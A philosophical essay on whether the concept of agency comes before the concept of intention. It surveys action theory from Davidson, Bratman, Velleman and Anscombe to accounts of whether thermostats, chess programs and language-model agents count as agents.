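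In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and cannot behave in any way, but have thoughts and feelings about the weather. If such creatures are possible, a subject could have beliefs and desires without being an agent.

It is much less clear that a Weather Watcher could *intend* anything, since it can long for sunshine but cannot settle on doing something about the clouds. A defender of the bearer argument could therefore say that an intention, unlike a belief, needs an agent and not just a subject. This seems right, but the reason is that to intend is to be set on *doing* something, so the argument now depends on what people intend rather than on the fact that intentions have owners.

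### The content argument

People can want almost anything, perhaps even things they know to be logically impossible. They seem able to intend much less. Ferrero, in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, quotes Annette Baier's view that a person's intentions must concern her "own future actions". This suggests a second argument:

1. To intend is to intend to do something.
2. What a person intends to do is an action of her own.
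3. So nobody can understand what an intention is without the idea of an action of one's own.
4. An action is something an agent does.
5. So nobody can understand what an intention is without the idea of an agent.

Núñez argues against the view that people can intend only their own actions. Suppose a father is determined that his son will learn to swim. He books lessons, turns down invitations that clash with them, and does not keep reconsidering. If an intention is a set of dispositions like these, he intends something his son will do. But the dispositions include a readiness to do things himself, and a father who waited would only be hoping. So even if he can intend someone else's action, we still need the idea of the father acting to understand his intention.

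One could also try to describe what people intend without mentioning actions. In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle proposed that when someone raises her arm, the content of her intention-in-action is roughly that her arm goes up as a result of this very intention. That content includes a movement and a cause but no action, and it seems incomplete. If a surgeon works a paralysed climber's muscles by remote control in response to the climber's intention, the muscles move as a result of that intention, but the climber intended to move them himself.

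The content argument is therefore fairly strong for the idea of action, but the step to the idea of an agent is less direct. Suppose a woman watches a live video of someone in a maze and does not realise that she is watching herself. She may want that person to turn left without intending to turn left. So an intention to turn left is not just an attitude towards a particular person's turning left. Lucy O'Brien (2017), in *Actions as Prime*, suggests leaving the agent out of the description of what someone intends. If the woman did intend to turn, she would intend just *to turn left*, a description that does not allow for somebody else doing the turning.

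If O'Brien is right, what people intend includes an action but no reference to an agent. We can still infer an agent from the action by adding the premise that actions are things agents do. But the argument then depends on that premise about action, and a philosopher who could explain action without agents would not have to accept its conclusion.

### Defining several terms together

The content argument seems to make the standard conception circular, since its defenders explain action through intention and must now explain intention through action. They can answer that definitions may depend on each other without being viciously circular. David Lewis showed how in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's.

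Suppose someone knows what doors and bolts are but has never heard of keys or locks. We can define both words for her at once:

1. We state what keys and locks do: "A key fits into a lock, turning the key in the lock slides the bolt, and the lock holds the bolt still when the key is not in it."
2. We replace the new words with variables: "There are an x and a y such that x fits into y, turning x in y slides the bolt, and y holds the bolt still when x is not in it."
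3. We define a key as whatever plays the part of x, and a lock as whatever plays the part of y.

The definitions of "key" and "lock" refer to each other, but the sentence with the variables contains only words she already knew, so she can learn both words without learning either first.

Lewis applied the method to mental states, which he defined by their typical causes and effects. A defender of the standard theory could try to define "intention", "action" and "agent" together in the same way. An intention would be a state that arises from an agent's beliefs and desires, persists until the time to act, and causes an action. An action would be a movement that such a state causes and guides, and an agent would be the thing that has the states and makes the movements. This approach fits the standard theory well because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency,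 the theory holds that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation.

Joint definition works only if the remaining words do not describe actions. A defender would have to replace "makes the movements", and also "decides" or "carries out" in a fuller version. The defender would also have to explain how an intention guides a movement in the right way, and no explanation is yet generally accepted. So joint definition answers the charge of circularity, but does not show that anyone can complete the definition.

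A completed definition would make the three concepts depend on one another rather than put intention first. That mutual dependence is hard to reconcile with Levy's evidence that children grasp intentional action before intention.

Defining agents and intentions together might obscure a real order among the concepts. We can understand locks without keys, since a combination lock has no key and we can define it by what it does to the bolt, but we cannot understand keys without locks. If spiders are agents that intend nothing, agency may be related to intention in the same way. We could then define agents without mentioning intentions, even if we could also define the two together.

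### The role argument

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had already produced in him a resolution to end the friendship. A desire led to an intention, and the intention led to what he said, as the standard theory requires. Yet he might feel that the words came from his resentment rather than from him.

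Velleman uses such cases to argue that the standard theory leaves out the agent's part:

1. When a person acts in the fullest sense, she herself plays a part in producing the action.
2. She can disown the beliefs, desires and intentions that the standard theory mentions.
3. If she can disown a state, it can cause her to move without her playing that part.
4. So the standard theory does not explain what it is for a person to act in the fullest sense.

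A conclusion about priority requires the further premise that only an account that starts from the agent can supply what is missing. Velleman does not add this premise. Speaks (2004) explains in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* that Velleman still wants to reduce an agent's causing something to causation by events, and objects only to how the standard theory does so.

Velleman therefore looks for a mental state that could play the agent's part. Frankfurt had suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she has a second-order desire to be moved by it. An unwilling addict, for example, wants heroin but also wants not to act on that craving. Gary Watson objected that a person could disown the second-order desire too, and proposed that people identify with desires that fit their values. But people can also become alienated from their values. Someone brought up to value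 thrift may come to see it as a hang-up.

Velleman concludes that the state must be one that nobody can stand back from and assess. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If someone asks whether to go along with this desire, she is already looking for a reason, so the desire is already moving her. In his view, she could not suppress it without ceasing to be an agent. When she hesitates between two motives, the desire adds its force to the one that gives her the better reason.

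Speaks doubts that a single desire can do all this. An agent plausibly cannot lose the desire to act for *some* reason, but that desire does not help her choose between motives that each provide a reason. A desire to act for the *best* reason would help her choose, but people can surely lose it and still be agents.

Mele rejects the search for a desire that plays the role of the agent, according to the encyclopedia's entry on agency. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and a desire does none of these things, so saying that it plays the agent's role is at best a metaphor. He also thinks that Velleman confuses taking part badly with not taking part. An addict who disowns her craving still finds the money, goes to the dealer and fills the syringe. For Mele, a human agent is a human being who acts, even defectively. The standard theory is about what it is to act intentionally, and need not also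 explain self-control or wholeheartedness.

This reply to the argument from disowned motives is convincing, because it is hard to believe that nobody bought the heroin. The reply also removes the reason for starting from the agent. If an agent is just a being that acts, a philosopher can explain acting first and derive the idea of an agent from it.

Bratman accepts more of Velleman's worry, but answers it with intentions. He agrees that the standard theory does not explain self-government, and he explains it through policies about which of one's own desires to treat as reasons. A woman might have a policy of giving no weight to envy when she assesses her colleagues' work. Bratman holds that such policies have the authority to determine where she stands, because they help to unify her life over time. A policy can have this authority even though she could later revise or disown it. For Bratman,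 even the fullest kind of agency therefore depends on intentions of a certain kind.

### Whether the agent is missing from every action

Jennifer Hornsby agrees with Mele that an agent is a human being who acts, but thinks the standard theory leaves the agent out of every action, including the addict's. In *Agency and Alienation*, she criticises Velleman for accepting the theory in the defective cases and trying to repair it only for the remaining cases. If an account that contains only states and events leaves people out, adding another state will not include them.

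Hornsby illustrates this with Jane, who learns everything about the electrical and chemical events that lead to an arm moving. The account she learns from never mentions an organism. Jane can understand how an arm comes to rise, but Hornsby thinks she could still reasonably be puzzled about what it is for someone to *raise* an arm, because the account doesn't present any of these events as somebody doing something.

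Jane's puzzlement supports the claim that we cannot derive the idea of an agent from descriptions that omit agents. It does not support the claim that agents are something more than the events, because the events she has learned about may constitute someone's raising an arm even if she cannot tell this from the description.

Lilian O'Brien reports a related reply from philosophers who explain action by mental events. They say the agent has not disappeared, because the beliefs and desires in their account are *hers*. They are using the bearer argument's first premise to defend the opposing view. The reply is good if "hers" means only that the states occur in a particular organism. But if it means that the states belong to someone who acts on them, these philosophers are assuming what they set out to explain.

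Hornsby also argues from what people want to know when they ask why someone did something. In *Agency and Actions* (2004), she imagines a woman who spoils a show to take revenge on its producer. The woman might have put a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink, or she might have failed to turn up. If she did not turn up, no movement of her body was her spoiling the show. Either way, the explanation is that *she* spoiled the show because she wanted revenge. Hornsby concludes that we are explaining something about a person, not why a bodily movement occurred.

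This is a serious problem for the claim that all intentional doings are movements with mental causes. It is less of a problem for those who put intention first, since they can say that the woman stayed away because she intended to spoil the show. They have to give up the idea that every intentional doing is an event, but they can still hold that an intention makes a doing intentional.

Hornsby's account of raising an arm has three conditions. The person tries to raise it, she thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, and it rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this is circular, since "capacity to raise it" already mentions raising it, and she does not aim to analyse action into simpler parts. But she also introduces human agency through the idea of doing something intentionally, so she rejects the standard theory while keeping much of the standard conception. For her, agency and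 intentional action are introduced together, and neither is a prior concept that explains the other.

### Starting from the agent

Agent-causalists go further and treat the agent's power to act as basic. They hold that when a woman raises her arm, she causes something to happen, and that this is not shorthand for saying that a state or event inside her causes it. Some add that agents can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. On that view, intentions may strongly influence how someone uses her power to act, but having the power does not consist in having intentions. Agency is then clearly prior to intention, and also to action, since actions are exercises of the power.

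Davidson's dilemma was that an agent's causing a movement is either a further event, which itself needs explaining, or nothing more than her being the agent of it. Alvarez and Hyman avoid the first option by denying that agents cause their actions. On their view, a woman who raises her arm causes it to rise, and her action is her causing this, which is not an event. But they then face the second option, because we still want to know how her causing her arm to rise differs from a spasm making it rise.

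Agent-causalists disagree about how much causation by agents differs from other causation. The encyclopedia's entry on action contrasts Roderick Chisholm's classic version of 1964 with Erasmus Mayr's of 2011, in which Mayr tries to show that human agency is not essentially different from the way other substances cause things. In *Agent causation*, Timothy O'Connor treats causation by agents and causation by events as distinct species of a primitive idea of causal production.

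Mayr's approach makes agent-causation less mysterious but weakens it as support for the claim that agency comes before intention. If acid causes metal to dissolve in much the same way as a woman causes her arm to rise, the basic concept of an agent is the broad one, which also covers things like fire. To reach the narrower concept, we have to say what the woman has that the acid lacks, and intention is one obvious answer. O'Connor's approach avoids this problem but requires us to accept a kind of causation special to agents.

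C. D. Broad raised another difficulty. A woman who raises her arm at noon also existed at eleven o'clock, so naming her as the cause does not explain why her arm went up at noon. An agent-causalist can answer that she noticed something at noon that gave her a reason to raise it. This explains the timing, but by citing a mental event, as the standard theory does. The agent-causalist has to add that the event only gave her an opportunity or an incentive, and that she, rather than the event, caused her arm to rise.

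### Starting from action

Anscombe's test for intentional action is the question "Why?", in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. If we ask a man working a pump why he is moving his arm up and down, he may answer that he is pumping water. If we then ask why he is pumping, he may say that he is filling the cistern. Anscombe recognised that "reason for acting" and this sense of "Why?" need explaining together, so we cannot take either for granted in explaining the other.

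Each of the man's answers describes more of what he is doing. His intention in moving his arm is to fill the cistern, which is itself something he is doing. We find the intention in this wider action rather than in an earlier state inside him. Anscombe thought that the man knows what he is doing without having to observe himself, and that this knowledge helps make his movements the action they are.

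On this account, intentional action comes before intention as a separate state of mind, but the agent does not come before intentional action. We need someone to put the question to, but what matters about him is that he is acting and can say why. Anscombe thought animals could have intentions even though they cannot answer, since we can describe a cat as crouching and creeping along in order to catch a bird. If so, the "in order to" explanation is what makes the action intentional, and the conversation is only the clearest way to show that explanation.

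Michael Thompson develops this approach in *Life and Action* (2008). In his view, the basic way to explain an action is to mention a larger action of which it is a part. Asked why she is breaking eggs, a cook may say "I'm making an omelette" or "I want to make an omelette". Thompson takes the first answer to be more basic, whereas philosophers often treat the second as the real explanation and the first as a loose substitute.

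He argues that every such part has smaller parts that are also intentional actions. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone along a path also intentionally pushes it halfway, a quarter of the way, and so on for any initial stretch, however short. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for a first movement that a mental state set off.

Thompson fits intentions into the same pattern. Saying that the cook *is making* an omelette means that the making is under way but not complete, and she may never finish. Saying that she *intends* to make one also relates her to an incomplete omelette-making, but usually at an earlier stage. On this account, an intention would be a stage of an unfolding action rather than a separate cause of it.

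A woman who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer seems to be a counterexample to Thompson's view, since no action ever unfolds. The view allows a partial reply. A woman can be building a squirrel house this weekend even while she is asleep on Saturday night, so an action in progress can contain long gaps, and a gap before the first nail may be no stranger than a later one. However, it is a stretch to say that a child who intends to become a surgeon is already at an early stage of becoming one. If nothing she does for ten years is part of becoming a surgeon, she seems to have an intention during that time but no action in progress.

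Even if Thompson can answer this, his account makes only action prior to intention. He explains an intention by its place in an action, and one part of an action by the rest. The agent is whoever is doing all the parts, but Thompson does not explain action by first saying what an agent is.

Lucy O'Brien also resists breaking actions down into components. *Actions as basic* (2017) holds that attempts to build actions out of intentions, tryings and bodily movements face problems, and that actions are as basic in psychological explanation as these proposed components. *Actions as Prime* compares this view with Williamson's account of knowledge, which holds that knowing cannot be divided into a purely internal condition, such as a state of mind, and a purely external one, such as a fact about the weather.

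O'Brien thinks the comparison needs care. When someone knows that it is raining, the rain is distinct from her knowing. But to succeed in walking, she seems to need only to walk. So if we try to divide her walking into an intention and what would fulfil it, one of the parts is the walking itself. O'Brien allows that this is less plausible when someone acts on another object. If Polly puts the kettle on the stove, we can describe the result, that the kettle is on the stove, without mentioning anything Polly does.

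A defender of the standard theory could say the same about walking and describe the result as legs moving in a certain pattern. She would then have to explain how an intention must produce that pattern for it to count as walking, which is again the problem of the right kind of cause.

O'Brien's account gives the agent a larger place than Thompson's does, because O'Brien holds that anyone who changes something by acting also changes herself. The agent is what she acts *with*, not another object that she acts on. But this introduces the agent together with the action, not before it. O'Brien's claim about intention is also modest. She argues that understanding intentions is *not prior* to understanding actions. Someone could accept this and still hold that people have to understand the two together.

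## Whether artificial systems can be agents without intentions

Engineers call many computer programs agents without asking whether the programs intend anything. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong points out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive and act, without arguing that such systems really act.

If agency requires intention, a philosopher asking whether a machine is an agent has to find out whether it has the right mental states. If people can understand agency without intention, she can leave those states aside and apply a simpler test. More machines may not pass the simpler test, however, because such tests mostly drop intellectual requirements, which some machines meet fairly well, and keep requirements such as staying alive or having a point of view.

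Philosophers usually take for granted that a person can act and ask whether a particular movement was an action, but whether a machine can act at all is disputed. We can distinguish an output that a program has learned to produce from one that a faulty circuit causes, but this does not show that the program is active when it produces the learned output. Wong therefore thinks we have to settle whether a system can act at all before asking which of its outputs are actions.

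### Three systems

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and turns on the heating. A chess program represents the position on the board, works out possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects.

The third system is more complicated. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. Other software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To build an agent, engineers connect the model to tools. If someone asks for a new feature in a program, the model produces a plan and then a series of commands. The surrounding software runs each command and adds the result to the text. When a test of the new code fails, the model may output a diagnosis of the error and then a correction.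 Suppose the system continues like this until it has finished a task that would take a skilled programmer a day.

### Whether the machine has the right mental states

On the standard theory, a system acts only if its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a test for beliefs that does not require them to be exactly like human ones. A system's information about the world must have some internal structure, change in response to new evidence, and be separate enough from the system's motivations to combine with different ones. A thermostat fails this test because the bending of its metal strip both registers the cold and closes the circuit, so nothing in it could be a belief that the room is cold.

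A chess program keeps its representation of the board separate from its scoring. An engineer could reverse the scoring to make the program play to lose, without changing how it represents the board. Intentions in Bratman's sense are harder to find. A simple program starts a new search every turn, so it has no plan that resists reconsideration. If it has beliefs and desires about chess, it might count as acting under Davidson's early theory of action without having any intentions, although Davidson would have denied that it has beliefs because it has no language.

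The language-model agent's plan looks more like an intention because it remains in the text, later steps appear to carry it out, and the system works out the means as it goes along. But a written plan is an intention only if it guides what the system does. Researchers could test this by editing the plan halfway through the task and seeing whether the later commands change to match.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a general account of this kind of control. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. When someone raises her arm to vote "yes", her intention meets this condition better than the exact state of her neurons, since slightly different neural activity would have produced the same vote. List thinks we should look for similar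 high-level causes in AI systems.

One objection is that language models are only "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns and may give inconsistent answers to the same question worded differently. List replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that a system trained to predict text may develop beliefs because accurate beliefs help with prediction. He also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models contained representations of space and time that remained stable when the prompts varied. These findings make it more plausible that models have something like beliefs. However, an internal map of the world's cities plays the role of a belief only if it guides what the system does.

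List's "intentional agents" act on beliefs and desires but need not commit themselves to plans. So even if his argument succeeds, it might show only that some machines are agents without intentions in Bratman's sense.

### Whether its intentions are its own

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems are not agents because an agent must have its own intention, whereas people set the "intentions" of AI systems from outside. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium where Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre likewise distinguished the goals that people assign to AI systems from the ends that agents set for themselves. Anandi Hattiangadi made the stronger claim there that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions at all, and that they resemble agents because they reproduce patterns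 in what people have written.

Having a goal set by someone else does not seem to disqualify something from being an agent. A programmer whose manager tells her to add a feature intends to add it, even though the idea was his. A critic can reply that she adopted the goal for reasons of her own, such as wanting to keep her job. A thermostat has no such reasons, since turning its dial only changes the temperature at which the circuit closes.

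The language-model agent is a less clear case, because nobody told it to look for the cause of a particular failing test. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) agree that people still set most of the final goals of such systems, but observe that the systems form plans and sub-goals themselves. The critic might say that these really come from the developers who trained the system, but she would then have to explain why the programmer's intentions do not really come from the programmer's parents and teachers. At the symposium, Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who are themselves products of biology and upbringing. Hattiangadi's objection is more serious, because if the system has no mental states, the origin of its goals makes no difference.

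Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states that are about things *for the agent itself* and be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are also about things only for the people who interpret them. He adds that picking the next word at random from a set of probabilities is not choosing it.

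Keshet is right that randomness does not make a system the author of its outputs, but the system might still choose in some other way, for example by comparing two solutions and keeping the better one. Keshet regards this comparison too as statistical selection, in which the model does not recognise reasons as reasons. List would reply that a statistical description of the mechanism does not rule out the system having reasons at a higher level, just as a description of someone's neurons does not show that she had no reasons.

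Keshet also relies on the claim that models do not sample their own outputs during training, which is not true of all models. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a model generates several chains of reasoning and is rewarded during training for the better ones. More importantly for the question of priority, Keshet sets out conditions for moral responsibility, and a spider meets none of them but still seems to act when it walks.

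Whether a language model's words are about anything is also a separate question from whether the model acts on purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Jumbly Grindrod's argument that the words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and external facts. The paper replies that, even if this is right, it does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The paper also finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

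### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to identify intentional systems without looking for mental states inside the machine. As Wong explains, he distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we consider the system's purpose and assume it works. From the *intentional stance*, we attribute beliefs and desires to the system and expect it to do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour usefully and in many cases.

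The requirement of usefulness excludes some absurd cases. Steward repeats Dennett's example of someone who attributes to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but they are not useful because we already knew that.

A thermostat is a borderline case of agency. We can say that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but this adds little to knowing what thermostats are for. A chess program is a much better candidate, since an opponent who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will take an undefended queen. A language-model agent also qualifies. Someone who knows which test it is trying to pass can often guess which file it will open next, but could not work this out from the network's calculations.

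On this approach, successfully predicting a system's behaviour supports both the conclusion that it has the right mental states and the conclusion that it is an agent. We do not infer the second from the first, so neither concept comes first. The beliefs and desires we attribute need not include any commitment to a plan. A still simpler test, based on the infants' teleological stance, would require only that we can predict the behaviour from a goal and the obstacles in the way. The chess program and the language-model agent would pass that test too. Whether agency is difficult for machines therefore depends on what else the simpler concept contains, not just on whether agency comes first.

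Many people will object that being predictable as an agent is not the same as being one. List answers that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency, not its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

Wong thinks that behaviour alone is not sufficient evidence of agency, because people too readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes. If we learned that a hidden programmer had typed every command the language-model agent seemed to produce, we would stop attributing the behaviour to the machine, though the behaviour would have been the same. Internal structure can mislead us too, because philosophers and physiologists tend to start from agents they know and require other agents to have the same architecture, such as a capacity for language or a central nervous system. Wong recommends using both kinds of evidence. For the language-model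 agent, this means finding out how it does the work as well as whether it finishes.

### Machines and self-maintenance

Minimal agency requires no mental states, but it does require a system to maintain itself and to act by its own norms. Neither a thermostat nor a chess program qualifies, because the thermostat's user sets its target and losing a game does not endanger the chess program.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* applies the same conditions to language models. People build and maintain these systems, and it is unclear whether the individual would be the text, the network that transforms it or the hardware underneath. The norms also come from outside, because developers choose the error measure used to train the network.

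Language models partly meet the remaining condition, that a system be an active source of its exchanges with its surroundings. A model responding to a prompt is passive, like a ball rolling down a hill. Once its outputs become its inputs and it can use tools, it can change the conditions it responds to. The paper compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. He is plainly still an agent, which suggests that a system can be one even if it depends on external memory.

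The paper also cites evidence that models tend not to notice their mistakes until someone asks. This is weaker evidence against agency in a system that tests its own code and corrects what fails. But the main objection remains, because the system does not depend on passing those tests the way a bacterium depends on finding food.

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that every AI system meets all three conditions. Its hardware or software separates it from its surroundings, it uses computing resources to affect them, and its programmers have given it a goal. But the original definition by Barandiaran and colleagues requires the system to generate its own norms, and a goal that a programmer supplies does not obviously qualify. They also define an active source by how a system regulates its exchanges, so using resources is not enough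 to make a system one.

A machine might come closer to meeting the definition if it had to keep itself running. Suppose a language-model agent had to earn the money for its computing and shut down when the money ran out. Finding work would then help to sustain it. But people would still make its chips, and its owner could remove the need to earn by changing a rule. A bacterium needs food because of how its metabolism works, and nobody can remove that need by changing a rule.

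### What remains of Steward's doubt about robots

In 2009, Steward suggested that robots were poor candidates for agency partly because they handled obstacles badly. She relied on a 1995 paper by Rochel Gelman, Frank Durgin and Lisa Kaufman, which contrasted robots with animals that easily cope with unexpected holes, oil slicks and low branches. She reasoned that if a thing cannot get round simple obstacles, it is hard to tell what it is trying to do.

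This is no longer a good reason to doubt machines in general. Chai and Railton point out that driverless vehicles have to avoid accidents without time to consult a person. The language-model agent does not move through physical space, but it deals with unexpected problems, such as missing software, and then returns to its task. Some robots may still get stuck where an animal would not, but that is a reason to doubt only those robots.

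Steward's other reasons for doubt still apply. She also wrote that whatever guides a robot seems to need no point of view, and that avoiding obstacles is not direct evidence of one. The language-model agent also has nothing we would naturally call its body, although engineers could connect it to a robot. Steward does not think the concept of an agent excludes machines. She suspects that consciousness and agency will turn out to be biological, but thinks this is for scientists to discover.

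Steward also requires an agent to settle how its body moves. In her later chapter, she groups the paramecium with robots and self-driving cars, whose movements are settled by their programmes and surroundings. Adding random sampling to a machine's programme would not meet her requirement, because she wants an agent's movements to be neither determined in advance nor a matter of chance. She admits that explaining how this is possible takes further work, so if she is right, there is not yet a full account of how even a cow settles where to walk. List holds that an agent can have real alternatives even if the underlying mechanism is deterministic. If he is right, a machine might settle what it does in the same sense as a person.

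### The verdicts compared

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No. The same state registers the cold and turns on the heating | Doubtful. It may have something like beliefs and desires, but it settles on no plan | Disputed. Its plans seem to guide its later steps, but critics deny that it has mental states |
| Intentional stance | Borderline. Knowing its design predicts it about as well | Yes. Attributing goals predicts its moves | Yes. Attributing goals predicts much of what it does |
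| Minimal agency | No. It does not maintain itself, and its user sets the target | No. It does not maintain itself, and nothing depends on its winning | No. It partly regulates its exchanges, but does not maintain itself or set its own norms |
| Steward's conditions | No. It has no point of view and settles nothing | No, for the same reasons | Probably not. It has no ordinary body, and there is no clear sign of a point of view |

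The language-model agent has a better claim to agency on the standard theory than on either account that does without intention. The reverse is true of a bacterium, which counts as a minimal agent but has no beliefs.

Anyone who adopts Steward's conditions faces a difficulty, because the language-model system may behave as if it had settled on a plan and yet fail to be an agent. Steward holds that we can attribute beliefs, desires and intentions literally only to something we already take to be an agent, so she would have to say that the system has no real intentions, however well it plans. Hattiangadi reaches a similar verdict by arguing in the opposite direction, from the absence of intentions to the absence of an agent.

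### Agency by degrees

Dung replaces the choice between agent and non-agent with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many situations. A chess engine has it in a minimal form, but a pocket calculator does not.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to start behaving without someone else's intervention and, at higher levels, to learn how to behave.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world directly. People with locked-in syndrome have little of it, although they score highly on the other dimensions.
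- *Planning* is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time.
- *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, are enough for this.

On Dung's account, a language model without tools lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. The agent in the comparison also waits for a request, but it then works for hours and changes files itself, so it has more autonomy and efficacy. Its long tasks are also evidence of planning. It is harder to establish whether it can reflect on its reasons, since it might produce a convincing explanation that had no influence on what it did.

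On Chai and Railton's account, agency requires only minimal goal-directedness, so a system can be an agent without intentions. They also describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the situation, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They see little reason to deny limited agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds somewhere to anchor itself, or to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room. Requiring agents to maintain themselves would exclude the vacuum cleaner but probably not the larva.

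Profiles describe these differences better than a simple yes or no. However, the low threshold brings back the problem of distinguishing what an agent does from what merely happens inside it, such as the narrowing of a person's pupils in bright light. Suppose a language-model agent edits a file while the fan of the computer it runs on speeds up to cool the processor. Both processes are directed at a goal, but only editing the file is plausibly an action of the agent. To explain why, we need to know which processes belong to the agent as a whole. List says that agency belongs to the AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This excludes the fan, but we still have to explain what makes the remaining processes one system.

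Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an agent must behave coherently enough that it does not keep undoing its own work. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a great deal and to keep her friends' respect. If she kept switching priority between the two, she might achieve neither. Similarly, a language-model agent might make a program faster but harder to read, then undo the change to make it readable, and continue back and forth.

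Accounts like Dennett's require some coherence, because nobody could predict an incoherent system by attributing stable goals to it. But Shea points out that an account based on what the system actually represents internally does not guarantee coherence. A system could represent many goals and calculate well how to reach each one while defeating its own efforts. Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency, and thinks systems need them more as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

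Intentions in Bratman's sense play a similar role, since they have to fit together and resist reconsideration. This might explain why intention is useful even if agency could exist without it. A spider with few competing goals may not need plans to behave coherently, but a system that works on a complicated project all day needs something to keep its decisions consistent. That could be either an intention or a stable way of weighing its goals against each other.

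### Agency as a social status

All these accounts look for agency in the individual system. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is instead a status that emerges from social interactions and is inseparable from accountability. A system's status could therefore differ between observers or legal settings without any change in its internal workings. They add that companies may have an incentive to present their models as agents, because this can shift blame onto the models.

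Such an account explains why people argue about machines' agency when something has gone wrong, but it is less convincing as an account of all agency. Frankfurt's spider seems to act when it walks across the ground, whether or not anyone is there to hold it accountable. Timaite and Castelle could reply that this is a different and thinner idea of agency, but many of the philosophers who put agency before intention are trying to explain this thinner idea.

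Calling something an agent does not have to shift the blame onto it. When a dog bites a visitor, we can say that the dog did it and still hold the owner responsible for leaving the gate open. A company could likewise be responsible for damage done by a language-model agent, even if the system itself acted.

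## Intention in formal models of agents and in the law

Computer scientists usually define an agent without mentioning intentions. If they define intention at all, they define it for a system they already take to be an agent. Lawyers also have a practical reason to separate the two ideas, because liability often depends on what someone intended and it is unclear whether a computer program intends anything.

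### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis specifies directly how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a function that the system optimises, such as its success in reaching some place, and derives the outputs from that. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of hypothesis equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

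P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would have produced the observed outputs from those inputs, and D is the probability that a device would have. Each is a weighted average over many specific hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent hypotheses for a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device hypothesis was a rule for choosing the next move from the last move and what was in front of the triangle. Each agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for a particular balloon, perhaps with some mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it followed the walls, the device explanation was far more probable, because a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicted its path.

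The answer depends on the observer's starting hypotheses, and Orseau and colleagues accept that one can describe any physical system either way. They also assume that the observer already knows where the system begins and ends, so she cannot use the calculation to determine whether a whole creature or only a mechanism inside it is pursuing the goal.

An agent in this sense needs a goal but need not be committed to it. In one test, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It counted as an agent only when the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal, and under those hypotheses a change became less likely the longer the triangle had been moving. This looks a little like Bratman's idea that intentions resist reconsideration, but here the stability is the observer's expectation about the triangle, not a state inside it.

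### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. They object that a definition based only on what a system actually does might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it reduces the flow as well as anything could. Under their definition the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

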